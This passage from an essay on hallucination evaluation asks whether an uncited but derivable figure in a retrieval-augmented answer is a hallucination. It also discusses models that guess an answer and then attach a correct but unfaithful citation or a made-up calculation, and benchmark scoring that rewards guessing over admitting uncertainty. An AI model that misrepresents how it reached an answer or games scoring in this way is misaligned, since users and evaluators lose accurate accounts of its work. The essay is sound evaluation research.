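Someone can accept all the reasons for strict checking and still object to calling an uncited derivable claim a hallucination. Readers may have good reason to check such a claim, and a flag prompts them to do so. But "hallucination" suggests that the model made the claim up, when it could have derived it from the sources.

The researchers and the vendor on the strict side also make some of these distinctions. Yu and colleagues accept claims that combine several sentences. Niu and colleagues tag possibly true additions separately because, as they acknowledge, the criteria for hallucination vary with context. Primer tracks the ratio of hard to soft fails when it changes its system, which would make no sense if the two were equally serious.

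The strict side can answer that users need one simple warning. Most readers have little time to check an answer and would have to learn what labels such as "derived" and "supported on a named premise" mean. Yu and colleagues add that, in an audit, missing a hallucination can do much more harm than flagging an extra claim.

A single signal can be useful even if it doesn't explain what is wrong with an answer. Niu and colleagues showed this with a detector trained on RAGTruth's strict labels, which they used to choose between two models' answers to each of 450 prompts. Choosing the answer with fewer flagged passages reduced the hallucination rate from 52.4% to 41.1% for the pair Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and from 9.8% to 5.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

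Software can use a noisy signal to choose between answers, but people who see too many false warnings may stop reading them. Niu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to find hallucinations in answers to everyday questions. It caught 90.6% of the answers that annotators had marked as hallucinated, but the annotators had marked only 33.2% of the answers it flagged. Later relabelling showed that the annotators had missed many errors, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably justified. Deliberately flagging correct calculations would add more unnecessary warnings.

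A simple warning can also use the phrase "not stated in the source" instead of the word "hallucination". The phrase is short and true of B, the SBS sentence and sentence F ("The rise followed an advertising campaign"). Sarkar and colleagues describe InkSync, a writing tool that works in a similar way. It highlights text that appears to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it, for example with a web search.

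Leaving B unmarked also has a drawback. Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see the label "supported" may not ask how the source supports the claim. They cite survey evidence that people with more confidence in AI do less critical thinking when they use it. This is a good reason to show readers that the model inferred B, but not to tell them the inference is false. The case for calling B a hallucination would be stronger if users ignored milder warnings and heeded that one, but none of the evidence here tests this.

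### How the verdict depends on the task

The third position is that whether B is a hallucination depends on the task, because different tasks allow different kinds of inference. Van Deemter writes that "it matters hugely" what the task is when classifying errors. Sarkar and colleagues similarly expect the permitted kinds of interpretation to vary between summaries, analysis and questions about documents, and between fields such as law and medicine.

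Suppose that four users give a model the clinic's report and each asks for something different:

| Task | Does B belong in the answer? | Fault if B has no citation or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A verbatim record of what the report states about patient numbers | No | The answer presents B as a quotation, which it is not |
| A short summary | Yes, if growth is important enough to include | Little or none, since the user knows the source |
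| An analyst's report | Yes | The report is incomplete, because its readers cannot easily check the figure |
| An answer to "By what percentage did patient numbers rise?" | Yes, as the required answer | Little, though the calculation would help |

The verbatim record provides the best case for calling B a hallucination. Including a sentence in such a record amounts to claiming that the source contains it. The clinic did grow by 25%, but that claim is false because its report doesn't contain the sentence "Patient numbers rose 25%." A correct paraphrase would have the same fault, so the problem isn't specific to derivable claims.

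A summary does not have to use its source's words or include every detail. B could replace both patient counts and save the reader a calculation. But the shorter version omits the clinic's size, which a manager may also need.

Readers of an analyst's report may act on its figures or repeat them elsewhere. If B appears in a report that combines several clinics' records, they need to know which clinic and years it covers. A missing citation is then a serious fault, even though the percentage is right.

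The calculation task is the hardest case for a general strict rule. The only correct answer is 25%, and the report does not state it. An evaluator who counted every unstated figure as a hallucination would penalise that answer, but would pass a model that repeated the two patient counts without answering the question. Liu and colleagues make the related point that retrieval helps a model to find facts but not to work out information that it has to infer.

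Some tasks justify a looser standard. In the pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter and his colleagues told annotators to ignore phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The input did not support this praise, but a customer who complained would find it hard to prove false in court. The same sentence would be inappropriate in a safety inspector's report.

The third position is therefore right that the task determines whether B belongs in an answer and how much documentation it needs. But in all four tasks, the report supports the claim that patient numbers rose 25%. Only the verbatim record adds a false claim, which is about the report's wording. For the other three, an evaluator can treat the differences as differences in how well the answer followed the user's instructions, without changing what "supported" means.

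This approach requires the evaluator to know the task. For derivable claims, benchmark designers should therefore specify whether the user wants quotations, a summary or new calculations, in addition to the items Liu and colleagues ask them to specify. If a search assistant receives all these requests, applying one citation rule to them will sometimes penalise the answer the user asked for.

### The lucky guess

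The arguments so far rest mostly on comparing B with the report. Suppose two models receive the report and both answer "Patient numbers rose 25%", without giving a citation or showing a calculation. The first model subtracts 1,240 from 1,550 and divides the result by 1,240. The second ignores both counts and writes "25%" because it is a common figure in text about growth.

If hallucination is a property of the text, neither answer is a hallucination, because both are correct and the report supports both. If it is a property of the process that produced the text, the second answer could be a hallucination even though it is true.

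Most definitions of hallucination are based on the text a model produces. The formal test from Liu and colleagues also covers only the claims that a user can see, although they describe hallucination as "inaccurate (internal) world modeling". Neither model would count as hallucinating under that test. Liu and colleagues also accept that a model with an imperfect internal picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. It could also avoid hallucinating by making a lucky guess.

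The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* takes the focus on process much further. It rejects the term "hallucination" because the word suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has made a mistake, as when Macbeth sees a dagger. It proposes "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for truth. On this view, ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

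This argument would count both the lucky guess and the calculation as hallucinations, since both come from a language model. Every model would have a hallucination rate of 100%, so the rate would be useless for comparing them. The argument also assumes that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, which poorly describes a system that runs a calculator or code to work out the percentage.

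A more useful distinction is whether the answer depends on the evidence. Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that a successful result is not enough to show understanding without a "basing relation", which connects a system's explanation to what it does. In the clinic example, this requirement would separate the two models, because only the first bases its answer on the patient counts.

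The same problem affects citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. "Faithful" here describes how the model used a document, not whether the output agrees with the source. The second model could guess 25%, look for a suitable document and then cite the clinic's report. The citation would be correct but would misrepresent how the model reached the answer.

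Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. The exact rate is uncertain, because 57% is the highest figure they report and their experiment lacked a control that *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) added when repeating it. The distinction still matters for B, because a citation helps the reader check the percentage but does not prove that the model calculated it.

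Asking the model to explain itself may not settle the matter either. Chacón Sartori tested language models on two technical tasks. When the models tried to make compiled programs run better, their changes succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they adjusted the settings used to train other models, their explanations were right more often than their changes succeeded, by 30 points. The experiments covered only these two tasks, and the difference between them has a wide margin of error, but they show that a model can get the result right and the explanation wrong, or the reverse.

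The second model could likewise guess 25% and then write "310 / 1,240 = 25%" underneath. This would not reveal how it reached the figure, but the reader could still check the division. Asking a model to show its calculation is therefore a good way to make a claim checkable, but a less reliable way to find out what the model did.

To find out whether a model uses the counts, an evaluator can change them:

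| Patients in 2024 | Patients in 2025 | Correct rise | Model that calculates | Model that always guesses 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240 | 1,364 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,240 | 1,488 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 1,240 | 1,550 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,240 | 1,860 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The guessing model is right once and wrong three times. If it instead chose at random among these four percentages, it would have a one-in-four chance of being right each time, and a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about one in 1,000, of being right on all five of five separate reports. An evaluator can therefore learn about the process from the text of many answers, without access to the model's internals.

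The two views of hallucination lead to different evaluations. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is safe to use should compare its claims with the source, and should accept a claim the source supports even if the model guessed it. Someone choosing a model for future work should also test whether its answers change correctly when the source changes. Otherwise, a model could have a low hallucination rate on a single set of documents only because its usual guess happens to be right for them.

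This also explains part of the dispute about strict labelling. The argument that B is not a hallucination is about one sentence, while the argument that models often infer wrongly is about how reliably they produce such sentences. A model's poor record is a good reason to distrust its next percentage until someone checks it, but it doesn't make a percentage that someone has already checked any less correct.

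How evaluators score answers can encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam, who do better by guessing than by leaving a question blank. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly gains 0.25 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know."

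Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers instead of adding more hallucination tests. In this example, deducting more than a third of a point for each wrong answer would make guessing worse than admitting uncertainty. A correct guess would still earn the full point, so the evaluator would also need the altered reports to distinguish it from a calculation.
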